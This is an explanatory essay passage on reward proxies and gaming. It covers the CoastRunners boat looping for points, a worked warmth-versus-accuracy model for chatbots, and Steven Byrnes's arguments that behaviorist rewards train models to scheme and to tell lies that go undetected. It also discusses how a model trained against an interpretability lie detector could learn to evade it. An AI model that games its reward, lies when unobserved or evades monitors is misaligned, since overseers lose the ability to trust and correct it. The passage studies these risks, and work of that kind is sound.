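Many failures are also obvious under any sensible interpretation of what a system's designers wanted, and recognizing them does not require a complete theory of human values. OpenAI trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game called *CoastRunners*. The program drove the boat in circles, collecting the same bonuses repeatedly while it crashed and caught fire, and never finished the race.

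Mathematical results about proxies can also hold without assuming a unique true objective. Neth studies a model in which resources are limited and the proxy omits some of the things people value. Maximizing the proxy then drives everything it omits to the lowest possible level. This result doesn't depend on exactly how much people value each thing, although how good the outcome is overall does.

Neth illustrates the model with happiness and beauty, but the same numbers can describe an answer from a chatbot. Let x be its warmth and y its accuracy, neither of which can fall below zero. More of one eventually means less of the other, because

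2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Suppose the chatbot starts with x and y both at 3 points. Rewarding warmth alone raises x to 4.25 and lowers y to 0. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a person values warmth.

| Value of a point of warmth, if a point of accuracy is worth 1 | Total value at the start | Total value after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 12.7 |

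Anyone who values warmth less than about 2.4 times as much as accuracy will think the chatbot has become worse. But if the chatbot had started with only 2 points each for warmth and accuracy, even someone who valued the two equally would see a small gain, from 4 to 4.2.

Gaming could therefore mean raising the proxy in a way that makes things worse on every reasonable account of what people want. If no reasonable person would value warmth more than twice as much as accuracy, training this chatbot on warmth is gaming. If some reasonable people value it three times as much, they disagree with the others about what matters, and more careful measurement can't settle that.

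This definition also makes a non-gameable proxy easier to find. Under the strict definition, a useful proxy has to rank all policies exactly as the true objective does, so no single proxy can work for two people who rank them differently. Suppose that reasonable values for a point of warmth run from 1 to 2. The reward 1.5x + y is the average of x + y and 2x + y, the two ends of that range. It can't rise while both of them fall, so it is non-gameable under the looser definition, and it isn't trivial. But the designer can use this reward only if she can measure accuracy, and she was probably rewarding warmth because she couldn't measure accuracy.

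### Rewards that read a speaker's mind

LaCroix sees parenting as an encouraging precedent. Parents have never been able to fully control their children, who become as intelligent as they are, yet many children come to share their parents' values. LaCroix credits language for much of this. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the human brain also has an unusual kind of reward.

*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) calls a reward *behaviorist* if it depends only on actions and events visible from outside. Rewards based on door openings, ratings, sales or the scores of AI judges are all behaviorist. With such a reward, punishing a program for lying is the same as punishing it for getting caught. If some lies go undetected, training makes those lies more likely.

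Byrnes doubts that setting traps to catch more lies would change the program's goals. He compares the program to a prisoner who has been punished for several escape attempts. If a riot one day leaves the gates open and the guards gone, the prisoner will leave, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail but didn't stop him wanting to get out. Byrnes is mainly concerned with future systems that learn more as brains do. He considers current training from human feedback too weak to produce a program that secretly plans to escape.

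Byrnes explains in *Reward Function Design* (2025) that people sometimes get a reward just by thinking. Someone may realise an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment, and feel pleased. People also feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, and proud when they imagine how their friends would see them. If Byrnes is right, someone who misleads a friend can feel bad immediately, even if the friend never finds out. This internal reward could encourage sincerity without outside monitoring.

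The feeling would be of little use if it faded whenever nobody else was around. Byrnes suggests that the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings mainly when those people are physically present, and stops adjusting what it has learned when they are absent. So it can still apply those lessons to an absent friend, without learning from her absence that hurting her is harmless.

A designer might imitate this with *interpretability*, a set of methods for working out what the activity inside a neural network represents. For example, a model could lose reward whenever a detector found signs that the model represented its own statement as false. The reward would then depend on whether the model was lying rather than on whether a listener noticed.

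One objection is that the detector is also a proxy. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Byrnes quotes warnings about this from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz, two writers on AI risk. A model trained to avoid setting off a detector may stop lying, or it may learn to lie in a way that the detector misses. The developer may then also lose a tool for checking the model. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends research on such methods but describes the same worry. Byrnes agrees that using these methods in the straightforward way on today's language models is almost certainly a bad idea.

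He thinks a more brain-like design could avoid the most direct form of the problem by keeping beliefs separate from desires. In a simplified version,

appeal of a plan = w · b

where b is a list of numbers describing what the system believes about the plan, and w is a list of weights describing how much it wants each feature. The detector reads b. Reward changes only w, while b changes only when the system's predictions turn out to be wrong. Training on the detector's output can therefore make lying less attractive without directly making the belief "this is a lie" harder to detect. In an ordinary language model, the same training can change everything that the detector reads.

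In a note added a week later, Byrnes conceded that the separation does not always prevent the system from learning to evade the detector. If the system happens to come up with a lie that the detector misses, the reward will make it more likely to use that lie again. It may also learn gradually, through plans that evade the detector a little better each time. Byrnes still considers the approach worth studying, but says it may not work at all.

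A commenter on the post suggests a different way to make training easier to inspect, in which the training process would rewrite a model's written instructions and leave its weights unchanged. At the end, people would read the instructions to see what the model had learned, and could edit them or start again. The method works only if the instructions remain in ordinary language that means the same to the model as to the reader.

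The human example is also only partly reassuring. Byrnes acknowledges that human social instincts are less dependably kind in practice than on paper. Even a perfect reward for sincerity would reward people for saying what they believe, and their beliefs may be false. A greeter who would feel guilty about lying can avoid asking the supplier whether the coat leaks, then tell every customer that it is waterproof, and an insincerity detector would not flag him.
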